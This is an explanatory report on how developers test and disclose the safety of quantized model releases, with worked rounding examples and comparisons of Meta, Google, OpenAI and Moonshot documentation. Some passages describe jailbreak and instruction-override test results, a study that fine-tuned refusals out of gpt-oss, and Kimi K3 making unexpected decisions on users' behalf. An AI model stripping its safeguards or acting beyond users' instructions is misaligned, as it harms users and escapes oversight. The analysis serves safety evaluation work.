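# Safety evaluation of compressed and officially quantized model releases: what developers report and what regulators require

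## What a compressed release is and what testing its safety would mean

A large language model is distributed as a file of weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies the values passing through it. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives a simple example in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to produce 1.0. Current models have billions of weights, and the resulting files are too large for most people's machines, so developers often compress the model and publish smaller versions beside the original. According to *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google offers separate compressed files of its Gemma 4 models for the program llama.cpp, the server software vLLM and phones, plus an uncompressed version for people who want to compress it themselves.

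Developers also test their models for safety and publish the results, but each test runs on one particular file. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes the usual situation on phones and laptops, where the user has a 4-bit copy of a model that was evaluated at full precision, and the copy has usually been checked only for capability. If a developer tests one file and publishes five, readers need to know which one the results describe.

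A release artifact is the particular file of weights that users download or a service runs, as distinct from the model family it belongs to. A safety result applies directly only to the artifact that was tested, and extending it to other files in the family needs separate support.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization means storing a model's weights, and sometimes the intermediate values it computes, with fewer bits per number. Developers commonly publish the original model at 16 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so most weights change slightly. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) compares quantization to saving an image with fewer colours.

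One of the simplest schemes is Q4_0, a format used by llama.cpp. As Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, explains, the software cuts the weights into blocks of 32. For each block it stores one scale, and for each weight a whole number from −8 to 7. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, give a general formula for llama.cpp's formats, which for Q4_0 comes down to

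$$q = \text{round}(x/s), \qquad \hat{x} = s \cdot q$$

where $x$ is the original weight, $s$ the scale of its block, $q$ the stored whole number and $\hat{x}$ the weight that the model will actually use.

Suppose the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs, is −0.080. The software assigns it the number −8, which fixes the scale at 0.010. Here is what happens to that weight and four of its neighbours:

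| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.080 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 0.033 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.030 | −0.003 |
| −0.012 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.010 | +0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| 0.078 | 7.8 | 7 | 0.070 | −0.008 |

The smallest weight rounds to zero. The last one should have become 8, but the range stops at 7, so it has the largest error of the five. The other errors are at most half the scale. One unusually large weight therefore makes the grid coarser for the 31 others in its block, and small blocks limit how many weights are affected. By Kurt's approximation, each extra bit cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

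A block of 32 weights at 4 bits each takes 128 bits, and the 16-bit scale brings it to 144 bits (18 bytes), or 4.5 bits per weight. The documentation of *oxillama-quant 0.1.0*, a software library that reads these files, gives the same block size. A model with 27 billion weights therefore needs about 15.2 GB, compared with 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists nearly the same sizes for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 15.3 GB and 54.0 GB. Actual file sizes vary somewhat because llama.cpp's formats keep selected parts of the network at higher precision.

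### Three routes to a smaller model

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the weights of a finished model. The simplest form needs only the weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can do it with a single command. More careful methods also use some data. GPTQ, a popular one, runs a calibration sample of text through the model once and picks rounded values that keep each layer's output close to what it was, with no retraining. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) reports that this shrinks an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from roughly 16 GiB to 5.7 GiB. Two people who run GPTQ with different calibration text will generally get different files, even though both may carry the same label. Volunteers and small companies publish PTQ versions of most popular models. An officially quantized release comes from the model's own developer.

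Quantization-aware training (QAT) adds a round of training that simulates the rounding, so that the weights settle where rounding does less harm. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind typically ran 5,000 extra steps, using the unquantized model's output probabilities as the target. Rounding to Q4_0 worsens perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Yvinec and Culliton report that QAT reduced this worsening by 54%. Both the extra training and the rounding change the weights, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from either step. Anyone who wants to know how the official file behaves has to test that file, because outsiders may not be able to make their own copy. *QUASAR* (2026), a study of this kind of training, describes the 4-bit recipe behind Google's Gemma 4 files as unpublished.

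Distillation trains a separate, smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, so Google DeepMind sampled 256 of them at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then set the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescaled those that remained. Training then minimised the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p_i$ is the teacher's rescaled probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's probability. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student's weights do not correspond one for one to the teacher's, so there is no rounding error to inspect. The student resembles the teacher in behaviour, to the extent that training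 achieved this on the text it used.

Developers sometimes combine compression methods. Google DeepMind distilled the Gemma 3 models, then applied quantization-aware training (QAT) using targets from the unquantized versions. Some other developers train and publish in low precision from the start, so there is no higher-precision version of the finished model to compare with.

### Two kinds of safety test

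Dangerous-capability tests measure what harm a model could help cause, such as by guiding a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen or by finding and exploiting a software flaw. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance because they want an upper bound on its capability. Rounding a finished model discards information and adds none, so the original's upper bound will probably hold for a PTQ copy. A developer who found the original well below a danger threshold therefore has a decent argument for not repeating the test.

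That argument has limits. If the original is above the threshold, we can't assume that the copy is below it, because Kaya describes 4-bit copies as nearly as capable. QAT and distillation both involve new training, so "adds no information" is not strictly true of them. A capability score also doesn't reflect who can run the model, and compression can let many more people run it. Yvinec and Culliton point out that 4-bit weights of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fit on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the 54 GB original does not.

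Safeguard tests examine how a model responds to harmful or sensitive requests: whether it refuses, whether it shows bias, and whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its refusals) succeeds. A compressed model can score higher or lower than the original on these tests. Many replies lie close to the boundary between refusing and complying, and a small change in the weights can alter an early word and turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse. A model can fail by helping with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, so a test with only harmful prompts would miss the second kind of failure.

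*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) shows how an average can hide such changes. Across all the models in the study, the share of 250 safe prompts refused rose only from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits. But Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate rose 22.4 percentage points after quantization, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the same family, fell 15.2 points. Four models changed significantly at 4 bits, two in each direction, so quantization doesn't always shift safeguards the same way. None changed significantly at 8 bits. All four models are small, with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so these figures don't indicate how much a 27-billion-parameter release would change.

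### What a test of the copy involves

A variant-specific evaluation is one run on the compressed artifact itself. Kaya's study is a careful example. In one experiment, Kaya gave the same 400 jailbreak prompts to 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The 16-bit original complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the copy complied on 13. The difference between these counts, 41 out of 400, gives the shift of 10.3 points. Their sum, 67 out of 400, gives a churn of about 17%. Churn is the share of test items whose outcome differs between two models in either direction.

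Churn alone is weak evidence that a safeguard has weakened. Kaya also made 8-bit copies of three models, which predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals. In a test that forced replies to begin with the opening words of a compliant answer, the judged outcome changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the overall rates of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. To show that a safeguard has weakened, a tester needs to find a higher overall rate of harmful replies, not just a prompt that the original refuses and the copy answers.

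Showing that nothing important changed takes more than failing to find a difference. Before seeing the data, the tester has to fix an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as no difference. Kaya set it at 5 percentage points in either direction and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside it. On the forced-opening test, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B passed when an automated judge assigned the labels, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. Human labels on a smaller sample gave a shift of only +0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to establish equivalence. A developer who describes a quantized file as equally safe should be able to show an interval that falls within the margin, as the first one does.

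Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using builds converted for the study. The method would work on an official release with little change, but the results might differ.

### What developers publish

Outsiders mostly learn about a developer's tests from a model card, the developer's published account of a model. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such documentation as public material reporting basic information, training data, evaluation results and intended uses. Users need it to choose a model, and outsiders need it to hold developers to account. A system card documents a model together with its safeguards, such as the filters a company runs around it.

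Cards tend to describe a model, though, and people download files. Google's 4-bit version of the largest Gemma 3 model has a page to itself, but the document there, Google's *Gemma 3 model card*, bears the name of the whole family. A reader therefore has to work out which artifact each result belongs to. What developers publish about the safety of a compressed file falls into four grades:

1. Nothing said. The developer offers the file and neither reports a safety result for it nor presents another file's results as covering it.
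2. Inherited results. The developer presents safety results from the original, or from a teacher model, as valid for the compressed file. This may be an open statement, or the developer may simply reprint the original's table on the compressed file's page.
3. Capability results only. The developer ran the compressed file through tests of general ability, such as mathematics or perplexity, and published the scores, but no safety result.
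4. Variant-specific safety results. The developer tested the compressed file itself for dangerous capabilities, safeguards or both, and published what came out.

Some cards fit two grades. For example, a card may print new mathematics scores for the 4-bit file next to a safety table inherited from the 16-bit one. The safety results still apply only to the 16-bit file. The grades also don't measure the quality of the testing. A developer could get the fourth grade by running fifty easy prompts on the compressed file, but would have only inherited results for that file after months of expert testing on the original alone.

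A card in the first grade reports no result, but someone may still have run a test. Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms. Some acknowledged that they could run safety evaluations but gave priority to measures that help to market a model, so they may have had no results to publish. Others withheld information they could have included. One, at a startup that makes small, efficient models, admitted to limiting what he reports about bias, and another asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Seventeen interviews, many of them with people who fine-tune existing models, cannot show how common either practice is, and large laboratories may do things differently.

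Even when a developer reports safety results, loose wording can leave it unclear whether they cover the compressed files. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both the original and the quantized files, then states in its safety section that the models produced minimal policy violations "across all model sizes". Because that phrase refers to sizes and not formats, it would be accurate whether Google DeepMind tested all of the 4-bit files or none of them.

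## What developers report for their officially quantized models

In October 2024 Meta released four 4-bit versions of its two smallest Llama 3.2 models, which it had published at 16 bits a month earlier. The originals, named 1B and 3B, have about 1.2 billion and 3.2 billion weights. *Llama 3.2*, Meta's documentation page for the family, recommends the compressed versions for phones, tablets and smart glasses and calls them drop-in replacements for the originals. But Meta cut the longest text they can handle from 128,000 tokens to 8,000.

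Meta's documents report far more about individual compressed files than Google's do for Gemma. They also cover two very different ways of making a 4-bit model, and the method affects whether the original model's safety results could apply to the compressed one.

### Two methods, one file format

Meta made one version of each model with SpinQuant and another with a method it calls QLoRA. Both versions store most weights at 4 bits in groups of 32, keep the first and last layers at 8 bits, and round the intermediate values to 8 bits while the model runs.

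SpinQuant is a form of PTQ. It limits the damage from unusually large weights by rotating the numbers before rounding them. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and for any rotation matrix $R$

$$Wx = (WR^{\top})(Rx)$$

because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity. Rotating the weights and the input together leaves the output unchanged, but it can spread one large value over its neighbours. Take four weights of 0.80, 0.04, −0.04 and 0. Under the Q4_0 rule the first weight sets the step between grid points at 0.10, and both small weights round to zero. A suitable rotation turns the four numbers into 0.40, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.40, for which a step of 0.055 is enough. The combined error (the square root of the summed squares) falls from 0.057 to 0.033.

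According to Meta's model card, republished by manucif in *Llama-3.2-1B*, Meta tuned the rotations for 100 iterations on 800 passages from WikiText 2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, and then ran GPTQ with 128 passages from the same collection. This took 1.7 hours of GPU time for the 1B model and 2.4 hours for the 3B. Wikipedia articles do not show an assistant turning down harmful requests, so nothing in the procedure specifically protects the model's refusals.

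QLoRA is a form of QAT, and it took about 1,300 GPU hours for the 1B model and 1,600 for the 3B. Meta started from a 16-bit checkpoint that had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. It ran another full round of that training with the rounding simulated. Then it froze the weights and trained small extra matrices beside them. If $\hat{W}$ is a frozen weight matrix after rounding, the layer computes

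$$\hat{W}x + BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with few entries. Meta kept these at 16 bits, so they can make up for part of the rounding error. Finally, it trained the main weights and the extra matrices together with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely.

According to manucif's copy of the card, the QLoRA model and the original share a checkpoint from before that last stage, and Meta then put each through its own preference training. The QLoRA model therefore isn't the finished original with its weights rounded.

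It is still reasonable to think they refuse similar things. Meta used the same post-training data for both, including borderline and adversarial safety prompts. The SpinQuant model stayed closer to the original's weights but had no further safety training to repair any damage from rounding. Meta would have to test both models to find out whose refusal rate differs more from the original's.

### Capability scores for every file

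Meta did test each file for capability. The card has 19 scores for every quantized model, seven of them from translated versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Here are five of the benchmarks:

| Test | 1B original | 1B SpinQuant | 1B QLoRA | 3B original | 3B SpinQuant | 3B QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, English) | 49.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
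| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 40.6 | 46.5 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| BFCL V2 (tool use) | 25.7 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 63.5 |

Meta describes the accuracy of the quantized models as nearly the same as the originals' on its documentation page. That is fair for MMLU, but the 1B SpinQuant model lost more than a third of its score on tool use (9.8 of 25.7 points) and a quarter of its score on multilingual mathematics.

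Meta also tested a version with plain post-training quantization (PTQ), which it didn't release. For the 1B model, plain PTQ lowered the MMLU score to 43.3 and the tool-use score to 14.3. SpinQuant recovered two-thirds of the loss on MMLU but only about a seventh of the loss on tool use.

QLoRA did better than SpinQuant on most tests and beat the original model at school mathematics. Yet the 1B QLoRA model lost 3.9 points on following instructions, while SpinQuant lost only 1.1. Two files of the same size and nearly the same format can therefore differ from the original on different tasks. The MMLU score alone would not have predicted the tool-use score, and it is an even weaker guide to refusals, which none of the 19 scores measures.

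Meta's reporting on other matters is thorough. According to the model card that manucif republished, Meta timed each file on a OnePlus 12 phone, where the 1B SpinQuant model generates 50.2 tokens per second, compared with 19.2 for the original. Meta also reports that making the 1B QLoRA version emitted 0.381 tons of greenhouse gases.

### Meta's claim of equal safety

Meta gives no safety score for any of the four files. Under a heading that calls the quantized models safe as well as fast, compact and accurate, it claims that they have "the same levels of trust and safety" as other Llama models. It attributes this to having trained and evaluated the quantized models with its own data and frameworks.

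That reason fits QLoRA reasonably well but fits SpinQuant badly, because Meta calibrated SpinQuant on Wikipedia and lists as a key advantage that it doesn't need access to the training data. The underlying model did learn from Meta's data, but the same is true of every 4-bit Llama made by a volunteer, and Meta presumably wouldn't vouch for all of those.

The safety section of Meta's model card, as manucif reproduces it, describes repeated red-teaming (attempts by experts to provoke harmful output) and purpose-built sets of adversarial prompts. Meta also tested systems that combined Llama models with its filters for prompts and replies. For chemical and biological weapons, it relied on tests of much larger Llama 3.1 models. Meta doesn't say that any of this work used a quantized file, and the results it publishes for individual quantized files all concern capability, speed or memory.

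When Meta announced the models in October 2024, it used slightly different wording, writing that the quantized versions "apply the same quality and safety requirements" as the originals. A developer can set a requirement without showing whether a model meets it. If Meta checked the four files against a refusal threshold, it could have published the results beside the MMLU scores.

A safety check of a quantized model can be small. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) used 468 safety prompts for each quantized model, whereas MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions.

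Meta reports capability results for each quantized Llama 3.2 model, but the safety results are carried over from the 16-bit originals. The model card warns that systems built on smaller models will balance safety and helpfulness differently from those built on larger ones, and that developers should make sure their own system is safe enough for its use. This warning also applies to the 16-bit originals. The advice is sensible, but it leaves phone developers to run the safety tests that the claim of equal safety seemed to make unnecessary.

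### Gemma 3: scores from another model

Google reports less for its 4-bit version of the largest Gemma 3 model. The file, *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, is an instruction-tuned model, meaning one trained to answer requests. The benchmark tables on its page give scores for the pretrained models, from before that training, so the models scored differ from the file in training as well as quantization. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the page lists 50.0 for the pretrained 27B model, while Google DeepMind's technical report gives 89.0 for the instruction-tuned version. Part of the gap may come from the test conditions, since the pretrained model was shown four worked examples and the instruction-tuned model was shown none.

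The announcement of the QAT files adds only that QAT reduced the rise in perplexity from quantization by 54%. If plain rounding had raised perplexity from 10.0 to 10.5, the rise after QAT would be 0.23 instead of 0.50. Yvinec and Culliton give neither the actual perplexities nor the model size, so readers can't tell how large the remaining loss is. Their chart of human preference ratings doesn't show the loss either, because it uses 16-bit versions of every model. They say they did this to compare the models on equal terms.

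Google says several teams tried to provoke harmful replies about child safety, violence, hate speech and stereotypes. It also ran "assurance evaluations" separately from the developers, using prompts withheld from the model team, and gave the results to an internal safety council as part of the release review. Google tested without safety filters and reported "minimal policy violations" for all model sizes.

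Google doesn't mention the quantized file in this account, so readers can't tell from the page whether the company tested it. Google does disclose that all its prompts were in English, although it advertises support for more than 140 languages.

In the technical report, Google DeepMind says that human raters labelled replies to a large set of synthetic adversarial prompts and that the rate of violations was low, but it doesn't give the rate. An outsider who measured the 4-bit file's violation rate would therefore have to test the 16-bit file as well to compare the two. The word "minimal" is also too vague for anyone to check whether the difference falls within an equivalence margin.

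In the same report, Google DeepMind writes that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones, and that it therefore chose a streamlined set of tests for Gemma 3. This reasoning might explain the lack of safety results for the quantized files, though the report doesn't explicitly apply it to them. If Google DeepMind did reason this way, the argument would hold much better for dangerous capabilities than for refusals.

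### One card for many Gemma 4 files

Google released the quantization-aware training (QAT) versions of Gemma 4 in June 2026, with one model card for all four formats. The llama.cpp and vLLM files are 4-bit, the phone files store some weights at 2 bits, and the uncompressed files contain QAT-trained weights that have not been rounded. The card covers sixteen models, eleven of them compressed, counting each size and format separately and excluding the small helper models that speed up generation.

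wnfldchen, in *gemma-4-12B-it-qat-w4a16-ct-heretic*, reproduces this card beneath notes on a modified version of the model. The card for the ordinary files is Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. Side by side, they compare as follows:

| Part of the card | Ordinary card | QAT card |
|---|---|---|
| Opening note | Nothing on quantization | Explains QAT, claims similar quality to 16 bits, lists the four formats |
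| Benchmark table | 76 scores for Gemma 4 models | The same 76 scores |
| Example code | Loads the ordinary 16-bit models | Loads the ordinary 16-bit models |
| Results of safety testing | "Minimal policy violations" across all sizes | The same paragraph, word for word |

The QAT files are very unlikely to have scored exactly the same as the original model. *OSFP4* (2026), a study of 4-bit rounding methods, compares eight 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 31B with the 16-bit model on eight benchmark measures. Every version differed from the 16-bit model on at least five measures, usually by a few points or less. None of the eight versions was Google's QAT file, but 76 exact matches are hard to explain unless Google reprinted the original model's table.

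The safety results are also inherited. Google reports large improvements over earlier Gemma models and few unjustified refusals, again without figures. It has dropped the Gemma 3 page's sentence about English-only prompts and doesn't say which languages it used this time.

In its phone files, Google uses 2 bits, which can represent only four values, for the parts of the model that generate tokens, and keeps the "core reasoning layers" at higher precision. Google explains in its announcement that it did this to save storage without making the model less smart, but it makes no comparable statement about refusals. Kaya's experiments on chat models used 4 and 8 bits, so they don't show how 2-bit quantization affects refusals. The phone files also run on the cheapest hardware, since the smallest needs less than 1 GB of memory for text alone.

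According to the technical report, Google DeepMind applied QAT to the components that process images and sound as well as to the language model, with 8-bit weights for the 150-million-parameter image encoder and a mixture of 2, 4 and 8 bits for the audio encoder. The safety results cover prompts with images. If the testers used the uncompressed image encoder, those results are even less representative of the model that runs on a phone. Google DeepMind gives some evidence of audio capability by listing translation and speech-recognition scores next to the compressed encoder's size of 87 MB, but it doesn't compare them with scores from the same encoder before compression.

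For the language models, Google makes several claims about quality but supports none of them with benchmark scores in the text. Its documentation says the QAT models perform "nearly identically" to the 16-bit ones, the announcement says they outperform standard PTQ, and the technical report mentions a minimal impact on quality. Google published fewer numbers than Meta did in its 2024 model card.

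Seven safety tests could cover the eleven compressed files, with five at 4 bits (one per model size) and two for the phone versions. *QUASAR* describes the llama.cpp files as conversions or repackings of the same 4-bit weights that Google publishes for vLLM, so a safety test of one should be good evidence about the other, provided that someone checks the conversion.

### Copies made by other companies

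Red Hat AI and NVIDIA also publish versions of Gemma 4 in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. Google made the model, so these aren't officially quantized releases, but many users will trust them in much the same way because they come from well-known companies.

*OSFP4*, a paper by outside researchers, reports that Red Hat AI's version of the 31B model keeps 99.53% of the original's average score (74.86 against 75.22). Some individual scores changed more. The score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose by 1.5 points, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by 2.4 points and the stricter measure of instruction following fell by 2.3. All the benchmarks measure capability, so the 99.5% recovery figure doesn't show whether the model's refusals changed.

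A developer's safety text can reappear with a version of its model that someone else has compressed further, as it does on a model page hosted by FriendliAI for a version of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. NVIDIA's version keeps the attention layers at 16 bits because, according to the page, rounding them to 4 bits can harm retrieval, reasoning and work with long texts. The maker of the new file rounded them anyway, which cut the model's memory use from 20.07 GB to 17.81 GB and left room for longer texts on a 24 GB graphics card.

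The maker gives no test scores for this file. The expected quality loss of 1–3% listed on the page is a figure someone reported for a similar conversion of a smaller Gemma model. The maker also started from Google's QAT weights, which Google had trained for the Q4_0 grid, and rounded them to a different grid. Google's card appears further down the page. In it, Google claims similar quality to 16 bits and says that Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini, but Google can't have tested this file.

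### A compressed model with its own safety results

Meta has published safety results for at least one compressed model, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. This is the 4-bit version of Llama Guard 3-1B, a classifier that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and Meta reported the accuracy of the compressed model itself. In the Llama 3.2 model card, as republished by manucif, Meta advises developers who put the small models on phones to add a light safeguard such as Llama Guard 3-1B or its mobile version.

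| Release | Capability results for the compressed file | Safety results | Grade for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, SpinQuant and QLoRA | 19 scores per model | Claim of equal safety, no scores | Inherited |
| Gemma 3 27B, Q4_0 | One perplexity figure, model size not given | General statement that doesn't name the file | Inherited |
| Gemma 4 QAT models | Claims of similar quality, no scores for the language models | Text of the ordinary card | Inherited |
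| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | Accuracy as a classifier | The same accuracy figures | Variant-specific |

Meta probably reported a safety score for the 4-bit Llama Guard because the model's whole purpose is to recognise harmful text. Its safety score is therefore also its capability score, and Meta could hardly have promoted the model without one. A developer can promote a chat model on speed, memory and mathematics without reporting refusals. Llama Guard's accuracy can't replace the missing figures for the 4-bit Llama 3.2, because it indicates how many harmful replies the filter would catch, not how many the chat model would produce.

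Developers other than Meta and Google also publish official quantized files. Alibaba, for example, does so for its Qwen models. The table does not indicate what these other developers report.

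## Models that exist only in low precision

Unlike Meta and Google, some developers publish a finished model only in low precision, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. If these developers test what they publish, users download the same file that was tested.

### How gpt-oss stores its weights

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their weights are in separate blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of these for each token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did the post-training (the stage that teaches a model to reason, use tools and refuse) with the expert weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4.

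An MXFP4 number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. As *QATFactory* (2026), a paper on software for quantization-aware training, explains, each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which has to be a power of two. The model therefore uses

$$\hat{x} = 2^{k} e, \qquad e \in \{0, \pm 0.5, \pm 1, \pm 1.5, \pm 2, \pm 3, \pm 4, \pm 6\}$$

where $2^k$ is the scale of the block. The block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight.

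The grid is uneven, with wider gaps between larger values. In the earlier Q4_0 example, the two largest weights in the block were −0.080 and 0.078. The usual rule gives a scale of 1/64, and dividing by it turns them into −5.12 and 4.99. The grid has no value between 4 and 6, so the first rounds to −6 and the second to 4, which the model will use as −0.094 and 0.063. The weights were almost equal in size, but the first is now 50% larger than the second. Q4_0 kept them at −0.080 and 0.070. As with Gemma's QAT, training with the rounding in place can limit the harm.

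The published file sizes fit this description. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights, 114.7 billion of them in the expert layers. The expert weights take 56.8 GiB at 4.25 bits each, and the rest add 3.9 GiB if they are stored at 16 bits. The total of 60.7 GiB is close to the 60.8 GiB that OpenAI lists, and the model fits on one 80 GB graphics card. It would need about 218 GiB if all its weights were stored at 16 bits.

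### The safeguard scores and the file behind them

The model card doesn't name the number format that OpenAI used for its tests, but OpenAI states it in its introduction to the code, reproduced in *gpt oss*, a copy of the repository: "All evals were performed with the same MXFP4 quantization." Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) also note, in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, that the figures in the model card come from the release version. The safeguard scores therefore very probably come from tests of the files that people download.

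Here are some of those scores, in per cent, beside those of o4-mini, which OpenAI offered only as a service. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests, worst of eight categories | 96.7 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| Harder conversations: non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Harder conversations: violent wrongdoing | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
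| Harder conversations: self-harm instructions | 91.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Resisting a user who tries to override the system's instructions | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Bias test, ambiguous questions | 87 | 79 | 82 |

These figures are much more useful than "minimal policy violations". A developer building on gpt-oss-20b can see that users got round the system's instructions in more than a third of the test cases, and can plan for that. An outsider who converts the file to another format has a baseline. However, OpenAI used its own prompts and automated graders, which would be hard to reproduce exactly.

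The comparison with o4-mini doesn't show how much the rounding degraded the model, because o4-mini is a different model. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the file. None of these tests counts refusals of harmless requests, which is a bigger omission.

OpenAI focused its dangerous-capability testing on the 120b model and found it below the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The conclusion for the 20b model rests on those results. They are a reasonable upper bound, since the smaller model scored lower on nearly every capability benchmark, but it needs only 16 GB of memory, so more people can run it.

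### The worst-case study

Anyone with the weights of gpt-oss-120b can train away its refusals, so Wallace and colleagues did this themselves to see how dangerous the model could become. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. This brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and added expert data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

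On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High". It scored lower than o3 on the other internal biology tests. The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level puzzles but, like every other model tested, completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

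For this part of the evidence, however, Wallace and colleagues started from a "near-final checkpoint" rather than the release file, and they warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with the model card's. They do not state the precision of the retrained models, and we can't infer it from the release format. NVIDIA, for example, offers a recipe that fine-tunes gpt-oss in a 16-bit format and then converts the result, and an attacker with enough memory could skip the conversion.

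A worst-case estimate should test the model at the precision that makes it most capable, which is probably 16 bits. If OpenAI tested 4-bit versions, the model's true maximum capability may be slightly higher than it reported. The effect is likely small compared with the other uncertainties that Wallace and colleagues list, such as simple tools, limited training data and confidence intervals several points wide. The difference between the checkpoint and the release matters even less for refusals, since the study set out to remove them. Still, one sentence stating the tested format would have removed this uncertainty.

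### Kimi and DeepSeek

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, also publishes models with 4-bit weights. When it introduced Kimi K2 Thinking on its Kimi website, it said it had applied quantization-aware training (QAT) during post-training, with the expert weights as 4-bit integers (INT4). This roughly doubled generation speed. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, a news article, gives the file size as 594 GB, compared with 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. It adds that Moonshot kept full-precision weights during training, but only as a step towards the 4-bit release.

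Moonshot is as clear as OpenAI about which version it tested: "All benchmark results are reported under INT4 precision." In careful notes below the results, it gives token budgets and the number of repeated runs. It also discloses that the model scored 51.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, when it could reach a website that might contain the answers. Moonshot blocked the site and reported 44.9%. But the Kimi announcement has no safety results, so readers can't learn from it how often the INT4 model helps with harmful requests.

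Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. It has 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4 and uses 8-bit activations. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, covers 45 benchmarks but contains no safety score. The card also doesn't repeat the explicit statement about precision, though Moonshot trained the model with the rounding in place from supervised fine-tuning onward.

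The card's closest thing to a safeguard result concerns other companies' models. One of Moonshot's own coding benchmarks includes tasks related to cybersecurity and safety, so Moonshot discloses that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards refused 10 of the 80 tasks and that GPT-5.5 refused 3. It gives no such count for K3. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026), Moonshot warns that K3 can be excessively proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. It recommends stricter instructions for applications that need firm boundaries but doesn't report how often the problem occurs.

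Government evaluators have supplied some of the missing evidence. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

DeepSeek (2026) trained its two V4 models to work with 4-bit expert weights too. Its technical report has sections on standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents, but the table of contents lists none on safety. Those sections are unlikely to include a refusal rate, whichever format DeepSeek used for its benchmarks.

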